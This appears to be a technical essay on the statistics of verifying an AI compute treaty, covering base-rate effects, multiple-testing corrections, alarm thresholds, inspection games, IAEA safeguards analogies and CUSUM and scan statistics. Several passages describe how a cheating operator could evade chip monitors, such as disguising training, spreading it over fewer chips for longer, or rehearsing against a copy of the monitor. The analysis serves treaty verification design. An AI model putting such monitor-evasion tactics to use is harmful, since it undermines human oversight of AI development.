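Before any reading, the odds that a particular chip is doing prohibited work are about 1 to 30,000. A flag multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.99/0.001 = 990, which raises them to about 1 to 30. Lowering the false-positive rate can increase that multiplier far more than improving detection can, because the detection rate of 99% is already close to the maximum. For half of the flags to be real, the average chip would have to go about 83 years between false flags.

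The starting values are already optimistic about the monitor's accuracy. A daily false-positive rate of 0.1% means one false flag per chip every 2.7 years. If every chip had false alarms as often as Kimpson's did, more than 90% of the fleet would have at least one on an ordinary day.

The base rate also explains why good test results can mislead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports that 97.4% of the runs its classifier flagged as training were training, partly because most of the test set was training. With the same detection rate (98.9%) and false-positive rate (3.06%), only about one flag in 900 would be correct if one chip in 30,000 were training.

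The 1% is an assumption that makes the calculation possible. Nobody knows the true chance of a violation. Unlike the frequency of a disease, it depends on whether operators choose to cheat. If the true figure is lower, as it would be under a treaty that works, a smaller share of flags will point to real violations.

The 3% is also an average over two different kinds of day. On 99 days in 100, the verifier gets about 300 flags, all of them false. On the remaining day, it gets about 1,290, and three quarters are real. An inspector can't tell which kind of day it is from a single flag but could easily tell from the total, since independent false flags would usually stay within a few dozen of 300.

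### The same problem in computer security

Axelsson (1999) seems to have been the first to apply this reasoning to computer monitoring, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which covers software that searches a network's activity logs for signs of a break-in. The expanded version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), describes a hypothetical small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000 records, not far from the 1 in 30,000 of the fleet example.

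Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of alarms are genuine even with perfect detection, and 58% are genuine with a more realistic detection rate of 70%. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the security officer gets 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of alarms are genuine. He concluded that the false-positive rate limits the usefulness of such a system more than its ability to recognise intrusions does.

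He then compared published tests of real detectors with his requirement of 1 in 100,000. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. The detectors that looked for anything unusual did worst, while some of those that looked for known attacks came close to his requirement. This matters for chip monitors like Kimpson's, which also flag anything that departs from declared work.

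Axelsson took studies of operators in power stations and steel mills to suggest that most would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. He also mentions old advice to intruders to try to get past an alarm system while the building is in normal use, because guards who are used to false alarms are less likely to react if the intruders trigger it by accident. Treaty inspectors would probably be more tolerant of false alarms, since checking them would be their main job. But the security officer in his example sees two real intrusions a day, whereas inspectors might go for years without a real violation to remind them why they check.

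Axelsson admitted that his probabilities were assumptions and that he treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect. He did not think he had proved intrusion detection unworkable. Later researchers looked for ways to handle the low base rate. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, for example, proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all.

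### Two corrections for many tests

Two standard statistical methods for this situation start from a *p*-value for each chip, which is the chance that permitted work would produce a score at least as high as the one observed.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm in *m* tests to α. The verifier flags a chip only if its *p*-value is below α/*m*. For 300,000 chips and a 5% daily chance of any false alarm, the cut-off is about 1 in 6 million. This limit holds no matter how the chips' errors are related.

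Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a looser target, which is to limit the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose an acceptable false share *q*, such as 10%.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest *p*-value is no greater than *kq*/*m*.
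4. Flag the *k* chips with the smallest *p*-values.

The cut-off therefore loosens when many chips look suspicious together. Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate this with a trial that made 15 comparisons between two heart-attack treatments. At the 5% level, three results were significant under the Bonferroni correction, with *p*-values below 0.0033. Their procedure added a fourth, a reduction in deaths with a *p*-value of 0.0095, because its limit for the fourth-smallest value is 4/15 of 5%, or 0.013. They proved that the procedure keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results within the chosen level when the tests are independent. Later work extended the proof to some kinds of positively related errors.

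Either correction leads to more missed violations. Suppose 1,000 chips in the example fleet are training, and their daily scores average three standard deviations above those of permitted work, with both sets of scores normally distributed. This monitor is weaker than the one in the Bayes example.

| Rule | Threshold, in standard deviations | Violating chips flagged, of 1,000 | Compliant chips flagged |
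|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 0.1% false-positive rate | 3.1 | 460 | 300 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, *q* = 10% | 3.8 | 220 | 24 |
| Bonferroni, α = 5% | 5.1 | 18 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni misses 98% of the violating chips, but its 18 flags are more than enough to start an inquiry. It does much worse when the violation is small. If only ten chips are training, it has about a one in six chance of flagging any of them in a day. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does only slightly better in that case, because ten chips are too few to loosen its cut-off by much.

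The choice of rule depends on what happens next. Grosso and colleagues recommend limiting the share of findings that are false when researchers are screening for things to follow up, and limiting the chance of any false claim when they announce a conclusion. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure therefore suits flags, because a verifier can tolerate 24 compliant chips on a list of 244 if the next step is an automated check. Bonferroni suits alarms, because someone must investigate each one and it could eventually contribute to an accusation. Grosso and colleagues add that the follow-up must use independent data. Otherwise, the chance fluctuation that put a chip on the list will seem to confirm the suspicion.

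Neither correction removes the base-rate problem. When the whole fleet is compliant, every flag is false, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can only limit how often any appear. With *q* at 10%, false flags would appear on about one compliant day in ten. If violations occur on one day in a hundred, there will be about ten days with only false flags for each day with a real violation.

Both methods also depend on accurate *p*-values, which a normal curve doesn't give when scores have heavy tails. If the daily scores of permitted work followed the *t* curve described earlier, the Bonferroni threshold of 5.1 standard deviations would produce about 30 false alarms a day instead of one every 20 days.

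The verifier must also decide which tests to count. Grosso and colleagues point out that a result may look remarkable to a student who ran one analysis and unremarkable to the head of a laboratory that ran hundreds. Likewise, a 5% daily chance of a false alarm may seem acceptable to the team at one site, but an agency that oversees 20 such sites would get about one a day. The limit on false alarms should therefore cover all the sites under the treaty combined.

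### When a single finding is enough

A flag on one chip is too weak to justify a treaty alarm by itself. When the starting odds that a chip is in violation are 1 to 30,000, a flag must be 30,000 times more common among violating chips than among compliant ones to be as likely real as false. The flag in the Bayes example is only 990 times more common among violating chips.

Other kinds of evidence could meet that standard, such as inspectors finding a rack of AI chips running in an undeclared warehouse. Inspections create far fewer opportunities for error than monitors do. A fleet of monitors takes billions of readings a day, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country per year. Even if inspectors misidentified what they found on 1% of visits, a country would face at most one false finding every five years on average.

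Hidden chips are also more plausible than starting odds of 1 to 30,000 would suggest. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Many of those may belong to small firms.

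The treaty's rules determine what the discovery proves. Under the same draft, a cluster no more powerful than 16 H100s does not have to be registered, so a single chip in an unlisted building could be legal. An unregistered rack of 32 H100s would break the registration rule whatever it was running, but it would not prove that anyone had trained a forbidden model.

An alarm also requires a physical finding, because small error rates in registers and satellite searches can produce many false leads. If a register of 20.2 million chips gave the wrong location for one in 10,000, about 2,000 would appear to be at undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres large enough to hold about 100 H100s, so a satellite search that wrongly picked out 1% of them would produce 100 to 300 false leads. A register mismatch or suspicious satellite image is therefore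 a flag that someone has to check on the ground. Inspectors who have read the serial numbers of 32 unregistered H100s in an undeclared building can raise an alarm on that evidence alone.

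## Choosing a threshold from the costs of the two errors

Most evidence will be weaker than a rack of unregistered chips, so the verifier needs a rule for how suspicious a reading must be before anyone investigates. A sensible rule weighs the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a missed violation. A false alarm takes up inspectors' time, interrupts the operator's business and may strain relations between governments, while a missed violation may let someone finish a prohibited model.

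### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Let P be the probability, given a reading, that a violation is under way. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − P) times the cost of a false alarm, and staying silent has an expected cost of P times the cost of a miss. Raising the alarm therefore has the lower expected cost when the odds of a violation, P/(1 − P), exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss.

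By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the odds before the reading, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here p is the base rate, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the reading is under a violation than under permitted work. The verifier should raise an alarm when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Suppose a monitor gives the whole example fleet one score a day. Scores on compliant and violating days follow normal curves whose centres are three standard deviations apart, so a score *z* standard deviations above the compliant centre has a likelihood ratio of e<sup>3z − 4.5</sup>. If the chance of a violation on a given day is 1%, and a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio must exceed 99/100 to justify an alarm. The threshold is therefore about 1.5 standard deviations above the compliant centre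 (third row below).

| Chance of a violation | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold, in standard deviations | False alarms in a compliant year | Violating days detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | −0.07 | 193 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.73 | 85 | 99% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.50 | 25 | 93% |
| 1% | 10 | 2.26 | 4 | 77% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2.27 | 4 | 77% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 3.80 | 0.03 | 21% |

Two governments using the same monitor and formula could want very different thresholds. A government that deeply distrusts its rival might hold the views in the top row. It would want an alarm roughly every other day, sometimes on scores about 100 times more probable under permitted work than under a violation. The rival might hold the views in the bottom row and think one false alarm in 38 years was about right.

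A tenfold disagreement about the base rate moves the threshold as far as a tenfold disagreement about costs, in this case by 0.77 standard deviations. With a worse monitor, the threshold depends more on these opinions, which nobody can check. If the curves' centres were only one standard deviation apart, each factor of ten would move the threshold by 2.3 standard deviations.

The burden of a false alarm also depends on what the alarm sets off. The threshold can be low if an alarm leads only to a request for a few log files, which takes little effort, but it should be higher if an alarm sends inspectors to a site.

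### Fixing the false-alarm probability instead

Rival governments are unlikely to agree on a base rate, because an operator's government that accepted a figure of 10% would be conceding that it might well be cheating. A method developed by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson doesn't require a base rate. The parties choose only a maximum false-alarm probability, meaning the chance that one test of permitted work raises an alarm. They then use whichever test detects the most violations within that limit.

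That test also uses a threshold on the likelihood ratio. *Networked Decision Making for Poisson Processes* (2012), a study of nuclear detection, states the Neyman–Pearson lemma for a test with a chosen false-alarm probability α. The test raises an alarm whenever the likelihood ratio is at least γ, the value it reaches or exceeds with probability α when nothing is wrong. According to the lemma, no other test with a false-alarm probability of α or less has a higher chance of detection.

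If the parties settle on a false-alarm rate of 1% a day, the threshold in the example is 2.33 standard deviations. The monitor then detects 75% of violating days and raises between three and four false alarms a year. A government would choose this threshold if it put the chance of a violation at 1% and thought a miss about 8 times as bad as a false alarm. A government that put the chance at 0.1% and thought a miss 84 times as bad would choose the same threshold, so the two could agree on it without discussing their reasons.

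When each reading is only a yes or a no, the verifier can simply count the yeses, or flags. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) notes that comparing this count with a threshold is equivalent to comparing the likelihood ratio with a different threshold. Suppose a verifier makes 20 independent checks, each with a false-positive rate of 1%. An alarm at two or more flags has a false-alarm probability of 1.7%, and an alarm at three or more has one of 0.1%. To get exactly 1%, the verifier would always raise an alarm at three or more flags and would toss a weighted coin at exactly two. An operator might reasonably object to an accusation decided by a coin toss, so the parties would probably choose a fixed threshold of two or three flags.

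The lemma finds the best test against one particular violation, but a cheating operator can choose among many. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, therefore have the inspector plan for the worst case. For a given false-alarm probability, the inspector picks the test that minimizes the violator's best chance of escaping detection.

### When cheating pays

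The threshold can affect whether the operator chooses to cheat, so it can also change the base rate, which we have so far treated as a guess about the operator.

Let *g* be the operator's gain from undetected cheating and *L* the penalty that follows an alarm. Let D be the probability that cheating raises an alarm, and F the probability that compliance does, both over the same period. Suppose for now that the operator pays the full penalty after any alarm, deserved or not. A compliant operator can expect to lose F × L. A cheat can expect to gain (1 − D) × g and lose D × L. Complying pays if

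(D − F) × L ≥ (1 − D) × g,

which means that the detection probability must be at least (g + F × L)/(g + L).

| Penalty | Detection needed if F = 0 | If F = 1% | If F = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the gain | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 50.5% | 55% |
| 10 times the gain | 9% | 10% | 18% |
| 100 times the gain | 1% | 2% | 11% |

When the penalty is large, a modest probability of detection is enough to deter cheating. But a large penalty also makes false alarms more harmful to deterrence, because an operator who is likely to be penalized even if it complies has less reason to comply. In the last row, a false-alarm probability of 10% raises the required probability of detection elevenfold. No penalty can deter cheating if compliant operators trigger alarms as often as cheats do.

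This changes if investigations usually clear innocent operators. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) assigns the operator a separate loss for a false alarm, smaller than the penalty. If that loss is a tenth of the penalty, the 11% in the table falls back to 2%. Spending money to resolve alarms quickly and fairly can therefore strengthen deterrence even if the monitor doesn't improve.

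A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers detection, so the lowest possible false-alarm rate is not necessarily the best. Suppose the operator has disguised its training so well that the two curves' centres are only one standard deviation apart. If the penalty equals the gain from cheating, deterring cheating requires a false-alarm probability of at least about 25%. With a penalty ten times the gain, that minimum falls to about 1%. With a penalty a hundred times the gain, it falls to 0.05%, but the verifier then detects only 1% of violations.

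In a more detailed model, from *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), the gain from cheating grows until an inspector detects it. Depending on the size of the gain, the operator complies whenever the false-alarm probability is above some minimum, complies only when it is between a lower and an upper limit, or cheats at any probability. Avenhaus and Krieger add that practitioners use a conventional value, such as 1% or 5%, and that their method has not been used because it requires knowing both sides' payoffs.

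For a compute treaty, those payoffs are especially hard to estimate. A state that expected superintelligence to give it a lasting advantage might value an undetected training run more than it feared any penalty. If the gain were 100 times the penalty, even a monitor that never raised a false alarm would need to detect 99% of violations to deter cheating. The penalty also matters only if the operator believes that other states would impose it. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that when verification is weak, a state may also cheat because it fears that others will do so first. Better detection therefore makes cheating riskier and reduces the fear that prompts it.

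### Inspection games

The inequality above is part of a larger theory that treats inspection as a game between two players with opposed interests. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of such games in the early 1960s. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) presents the problem as an extension of ordinary hypothesis testing in which someone chooses the violation to defeat the test. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), the ideal result is an inspection scheme that induces the other player to obey the rules.

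Avenhaus's simplest example is ticket inspection on the Munich transport system. If inspectors check passengers with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, a passenger has nothing to gain on average by travelling without a ticket. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, checking one passenger in twenty would be enough. Avenhaus reports that the real Munich figures roughly fitted this formula. The inspectors still brought in only about half of what they cost, partly because regular fare-dodgers learned to recognise them.

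A treaty inspector who sometimes raises false alarms faces an awkward problem. If the operator is certain to comply, inspection can produce nothing except false alarms, so the inspector would do better to stay at home. But once the inspector stays at home, the operator does better to cheat. In the game's equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both therefore act unpredictably. Provided that a verified operator would rather comply, the operator cheats with probability

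1 / (1 + (s/e) × (D/F)),

where *e* is what a false alarm costs the inspector and *s* is how much the inspector saves by detecting a violation instead of missing it. If *s* is ten times *e*, the threshold of 1.5 from the first section's example leads to cheating 0.7% of the time. A threshold of 3 leads to cheating 0.03% of the time, because it cuts false alarms far more than it cuts detection.

A treaty is supposed to secure compliance, and 0.03% is still above zero. Avenhaus's solution, called inspector leadership, is for the inspector to commit to verifying every time, choose a false-alarm probability, and announce it credibly before the operator decides anything. In his model, the operator then complies if the announced probability is at or above a certain minimum, and that minimum is the inspector's best choice. Avenhaus and Okada write that various international safeguards systems already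 announce their procedures in this way.

Officials have often complained that such models assume a state might break an agreement it has just ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what would happen if the state broke the agreement.

Inspectors with a limited number of visits must also decide when to use them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises a game by Melvin Dresher in which an inspector must spread a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods, while the other player keeps count of the visits already used. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create a similar situation with its quota of 20 challenge inspections a year. If inspectors used up the quota by October, an operator could train until January without facing another challenge inspection.

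### Opponents who want to stay hidden

*Security Against Covert Adversaries*, a cryptography paper by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, considers an attacker who will cheat if it is profitable but does not want to be caught. Cankaya applies this idea to chips in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. He writes that cheating is deterred when the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain.

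The defender's job is much easier against a state that wants to remain a respected member of a treaty than against an openly hostile attacker. The attacker can keep trying until it finds a gap in the defences, but the state has to stay hidden every time. A monitor with a 5% chance of catching hidden training on any one day, independently of other days, has a 19% chance of catching a four-day run and a 79% chance of catching a 30-day run.

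False alarms add up in the same way. With a daily false-alarm probability of 1%, an honest operator has a 26% chance of at least one alarm in 30 days and a 97% chance in a year. Cankaya's condition has no term for this, so it applies only if someone can tell false alarms from true ones.

It will often be difficult to tell why a check failed, because the failure itself does not reveal whether the cause was cheating, a stray bit flip or a bug in the verifier's software. Cankaya warns that if operators can plausibly blame a malfunction every time, detection will have little consequence for them and deterrence will weaken. He also warns that if the verifier treats each bug as a deliberate violation, false positives will quickly bring down the agreement. He wants the parties to test the system for typical faults beforehand and to agree on a procedure that always ends in a finding of either error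 or malice. No one has yet designed such a procedure for chips.

### How nuclear inspectors set their numbers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to turn these considerations into figures that inspectors can use. It begins with the size of violation that matters, which it calls a significant quantity. This is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make one explosive device, including processing losses. The agency pairs it with a conversion time, the time it would take to turn the material into metal bomb components. The values below come from the 2022 edition of the *Safeguards Glossary*, which replaced the 2001 edition.

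| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

An inspection goal has two parts. The quantity part requires inspectors to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity during the accounting period. The timeliness part requires them to check periodically for a sudden diversion, and the conversion time determines how quickly they need to notice one.

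At nuclear plants that handle loose material such as powders and solutions, inspectors look at material unaccounted for, the difference between the amount in the plant's books and the amount its staff measure at a stocktaking. This difference is almost never zero, because every scale and chemical analysis has some error. The inspectors combine these errors into one standard deviation, σ, and use it to judge whether the difference is too large for measurement error to explain. According to the IAEA, the usual limits are 2σ or 3σ on either side of zero, which give false-alarm probabilities of 4.6% and 0.27% if the errors are normally distributed.

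The 2σ limit gives a false-alarm probability close to 5%, the convention in statistics, but 5% isn't an official IAEA value. The IAEA glossary says only that the agency sets this probability before the test and generally keeps it small, and it gives 1% as an example. The stated reason is to minimise the number of discrepancies and false anomalies that inspectors must investigate.

The chance that a given limit will detect a loss depends on the plant's measurement error. Suppose someone removes 8 kg of plutonium and the inspectors use the 3σ limit. If σ is 2 kg, they have an 84% chance of detecting the loss. If σ is 8 kg, as it might be in a plant with a very large throughput, the chance is 2%, and lowering the limit to 2σ raises it only to 16%. A thief can hide a loss inside an error that large, which the IAEA calls diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for). Repeated stocktaking helps,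 and nuclear accountants have developed ways to add up small losses over time.

For material in separate containers, inspectors check a random sample. The agency's common verification levels are low, medium and high, with target detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. If there are N items and a violator would need to falsify *m* of them to obtain a significant quantity, the sample size is

n = N × (1 − β<sup>1/m</sup>),

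rounded up, where β is the acceptable chance of a miss. The same formula could tell a chip verifier how many machines to open. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 altered chips in the example fleet, inspectors would need to check 690. For a 50% chance they would need 208, and for a 20% chance only 67. The real chance of detection would be lower if an inspector might look at an altered chip and see nothing wrong.

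Even a 20% target satisfies the deterrence inequality if false alarms are negligible and the penalty is at least four times the gain. The IAEA also adjusts its effort to the state, and may apply some measures at a reduced level if it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in it. In terms of the likelihood-ratio rule, the IAEA has lowered its estimate of the base rate for that state.

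Careful statistics of this kind help only with what inspectors measure. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest widely used nuclear verification systems, although those systems faced only a few known attempts at serious violations. An earlier version of IAEA safeguards focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and changing the limits on material unaccounted for would not have helped.

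### A significant quantity of computing

There is no agreed equivalent for AI. The limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which bans training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, could be a starting point. At the speed they assume, a training run of that size takes about 280,000 H100 chip-hours, or 0.13% of what the example fleet delivers in a month.

Scher and Thiergart describe a form of bookkeeping that resembles nuclear accountancy. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as much of it as possible, and the operator then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. On the figures above, the operator would have to account for more than 99.87% of each month's chip-hours. Ordinary breakdowns alone make that hard. If 0.5% of the fleet is out of service at any time, as in the Illinois cluster that Cui and colleagues studied, the chips reported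 as broken could supply a significant quantity in about eight days, so the verifier would need proof that they were idle.

Measurement error causes the same trouble here as in a large plutonium plant. If the monthly total were uncertain by one part in a thousand, σ would be about 216,000 chip-hours, or three quarters of a significant quantity. A 3σ limit would then detect the loss of one significant quantity about 4% of the time.

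AI computing differs from plutonium in several ways. Border guards can detect radioactive material with passive sensors, but as Ansari observes, chips give off no such signal. Used computing also can't be recovered, so the conversion time is effectively the length of the training run. For 3,000 chips that is about four days, which is shorter than the conversion time for plutonium metal. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as today, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of AI, so a treaty would have to lower its significant quantity from time to time.

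The limit would also have to cover the combined computing at different sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together, so a limit that each site met separately might still allow a large violation. Cankaya leaves open how large a covert effort would have to be to defeat a slowdown in AI development, whether that would take one training run or several, and how to count inference and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Without answers to these questions, a verifier can calculate the probability of detecting a violation but cannot judge whether it is high enough.

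### Any violation, or only one that matters

The choice of a significant quantity reflects an old dispute in arms control. Some officials think verification should be able to catch any breach of a treaty, while others think it is enough to catch breaches large enough to matter, early enough to do something about them. Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, took the second view when he defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to the US Senate. He argued that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation.

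One advantage of the stricter standard is that a rule everyone must obey to the letter is easier to interpret than one that depends on a judgement of military importance. Small breaches may also be practice for larger ones, and a state that sees its rival get away with them may conclude that the treaty is worthless. With AI, the size of a breach may not reflect its importance, since a small experiment could produce the insight that makes a later run much cheaper.

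The looser standard is preferable on statistical grounds. The draft treaty requires approval for training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which the example fleet could complete in 34 seconds. Any monitor sensitive enough to catch such a run reliably from the fleet's total computing would raise alarms almost constantly. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon argue from nuclear experience that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. Cankaya, whose goal is close to Nitze's, wants any evasion to be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter.

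A treaty can forbid every run above its limit, however brief, and still promise a stated detection probability only for violations of a significant size. Inspectors who happened to find a smaller violation could report it, since it would be just as illegal. Panda's distinction between two nuclear traditions, both of which a compute treaty would draw on, suggests why negotiators may still misunderstand each other. The IAEA looks for the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from civilian programmes, while rivals verifying an arms-control treaty usually check whether observed behaviour fits the agreed rules, which even a single forbidden missile would break.

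### Public, fixed or revisable

Inspector leadership gives a strong reason to publish the alarm rule, since a threshold can't influence an operator who doesn't know about it. Publishing the rule in advance also protects the operator, because a verifier who picked the threshold after seeing the data could make almost anyone look guilty.

Engineers can build an agreed setting into the instrument. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) used about 500 simple electronic parts to build a device that checks nuclear warheads. It counts only neutrons that arrive within certain time slots. They propose that the parties fix these slots during treaty negotiations. Technicians set the slots with adjustable resistors and then disconnect all digital equipment. Inspectors from either side can examine every part. A chip monitor that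 depends on machine learning would be much harder to inspect.

Publishing the threshold lets a cheat aim just below it. Cankaya points out that an attacker can build a copy of the monitoring system and practise on it in secret. An attacker who knew the threshold could adjust the disguise until the copy stopped raising alarms. But keeping the threshold secret offers limited protection, because an operator who sees which of its jobs cause alarms can eventually work out roughly where the threshold lies.

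A better compromise may be to publish the alarm rule and the false-alarm probability, but choose at random which records to re-compute and which chips to examine. The IAEA does something similar with short-notice random inspections at fuel fabrication plants, where operators know what inspectors will check but not when.

Thresholds will also need revision as new chips arrive and old references go out of date. The parties could fix the false-alarm probability in the treaty and let technicians recalculate the score threshold that produces it whenever the hardware or the permitted work changes. Inspectors would have to supervise each recalculation, because the operator could use it to hide training in the reference. The verifier could also use it to loosen or tighten the rule for political reasons. Revisions should therefore follow a timetable and apply only to later readings, so that neither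 side can move the threshold while an alarm is under investigation.

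## Adding up weak signals across chips and over time

A flag on one chip is weak evidence, but an unusually high number of flags can be strong evidence. Suppose the monitor from the Bayes example reads every chip in the example fleet once a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of those doing permitted work. Suppose also that errors on different chips are independent, which would not be true if many chips shared a fault. The verifier can then decide when to raise an alarm by counting flags, and the methods below differ mainly in which flags they count together.

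### Counting across the fleet

On a compliant day the fleet produces 300 flags on average, with a standard deviation of

√(300,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 17.

If the verifier sets the alarm threshold five standard deviations above the average, the threshold is 387 flags. A compliant fleet would reach it by chance about once in 3,000 years.

Suppose that 1,000 chips are secretly training, and that the operator has disguised the work so well that the monitor flags only 10% of them each day. This adds 100 flags, so the daily count averages 400 and reaches the alarm threshold of 387 on three days out of four. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips need nearly 12 days to pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the operator has practically no chance of finishing before an alarm. The verifier still can't tell which 100 of the 400 flags come from the secret training.

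| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Daily detection, 100 extra flags | 50 extra flags | 20 extra flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 352 flags (3 standard deviations) | 18 months | 99% | 47% | 4% |
| 370 flags (4) | 50 years | 94% | 15% | 0.3% |
| 387 flags (5) | 3,000 years | 75% | 3% | 0.01% |

Counting also avoids most of the difficulty of confirming very low false-positive rates. An alarm rule that acts on single five-second windows needs a false-positive rate of 5 in 10 trillion, which nobody could confirm. The count needs a rate of only 1 in 1,000 per chip per day, which the verifier can measure directly.

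### Small excesses that persist

An excess of 20 flags a day, from 200 disguised chips, would almost never trigger a daily alarm. It becomes visible over many days, because after *n* days the total excess is 20*n* flags while the standard deviation is only 17.3√*n*. The excess reaches five standard deviations after about 19 days, whereas the 200 chips would need 58 days to pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

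An operator could respond by using fewer chips for longer. Halving the number of chips doubles the length of the run but quadruples the time the excess takes to reach five standard deviations. With this monitor, both times are about six months when the operator uses about 64 chips, so a run on fewer chips would finish before the excess reached that threshold.

In practice, the verifier doesn't know when to start the 19-day sum. If it starts too early, months of ordinary days dilute the excess. If it recalculates the total every day and raises an alarm whenever the total is five standard deviations above the expected value, a compliant fleet will eventually trigger an alarm by chance.

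In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a solution for factory quality control, the cumulative-sum or CUSUM test. The verifier keeps a running total S and updates it each day from the number of flags *x*:

S<sub>today</sub> = max(0, S<sub>yesterday</sub> + *x* − 310).

The 310 is halfway between the 300 flags expected on a compliant day and the 320 expected during the violation the verifier wants to catch. On compliant days the total tends to fall, but it can't go below zero, so a long compliant period doesn't hide a later violation. With counts of 315, 304 and 331, the total rises from 0 to 5, returns to 0 and then rises to 21. Once a violation adds 20 flags a day, the total climbs by about 10 a day until it reaches the alarm level.

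The usual measure of such a test is the average time between false alarms. The figures below use a standard approximation that treats the daily counts as normally distributed.

| Average time between false alarms | Alarm level for the running total | Average delay in detecting 20 extra flags a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 63 flags | 7 days |
| 10 years | 97 flags | 10 days |
| 100 years | 131 flags | 14 days |
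| 1,000 years | 166 flags | 17 days |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only about three and a half days. This is a far better tradeoff than with single readings, where a stricter threshold soon makes the monitor detect almost nothing. With its alarm level at 97, the same running total would usually catch an excess of 100 flags within two days. It would take about a month and a half to catch an excess of 10 flags a day.

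The running total also accumulates any error in the assumed false-positive rate. If the true rate is 0.101% instead of 0.1%, the fleet produces 303 false flags a day instead of 300, and the time between false alarms falls from ten years to about two. To measure the rate to within 1% of its value, the verifier has to count roughly 10,000 false flags, which takes 33 days of permitted work across the whole fleet. A monitor that drifts with the seasons would need this calibration repeatedly.

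### Where the flags fall

Where the extra flags occur can matter more than how many there are. A cluster of 10,000 chips should produce 10 flags a day, give or take about three. If all 100 extra flags come from one such cluster, its total rises to about 110, which is clearly abnormal even without a statistical test. Even 20 extra flags from one cluster would stand out on the first day, whereas the CUSUM test takes ten days to detect them. They would bring the cluster's total to about 30, and by chance one of the fleet's 30 clusters would reach that count only about once in 370 years.

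The verifier usually won't know in advance where to look. A scan statistic deals with this by searching many groups of chips and correcting for the search:

1. Before seeing any flags, list the groups to search, such as racks, network clusters and buildings, over periods of one day to several weeks.
2. Give each group that has more flags than expected a score of *c* ln(*c*/*e*) − (*c* − *e*), where *c* is the number of flags and *e* the expected number.
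3. Keep the highest score.
4. Simulate thousands of compliant days and find the highest score on each.
5. Raise an alarm if the real score exceeds all but an agreed small share of the simulated ones.

The score is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio that compares the best-fitting higher rate of flags with the ordinary rate. An excess of 20 flags scores 0.65 when spread over the whole fleet and 13 when in one cluster.

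Without the correction, a scan would often raise false alarms, because on about one compliant day in three some cluster has at least 18 flags, nearly twice the expected number. The list of groups is made before anyone sees the flags, because someone who draws a group's boundary afterward can always find a suspicious patch.

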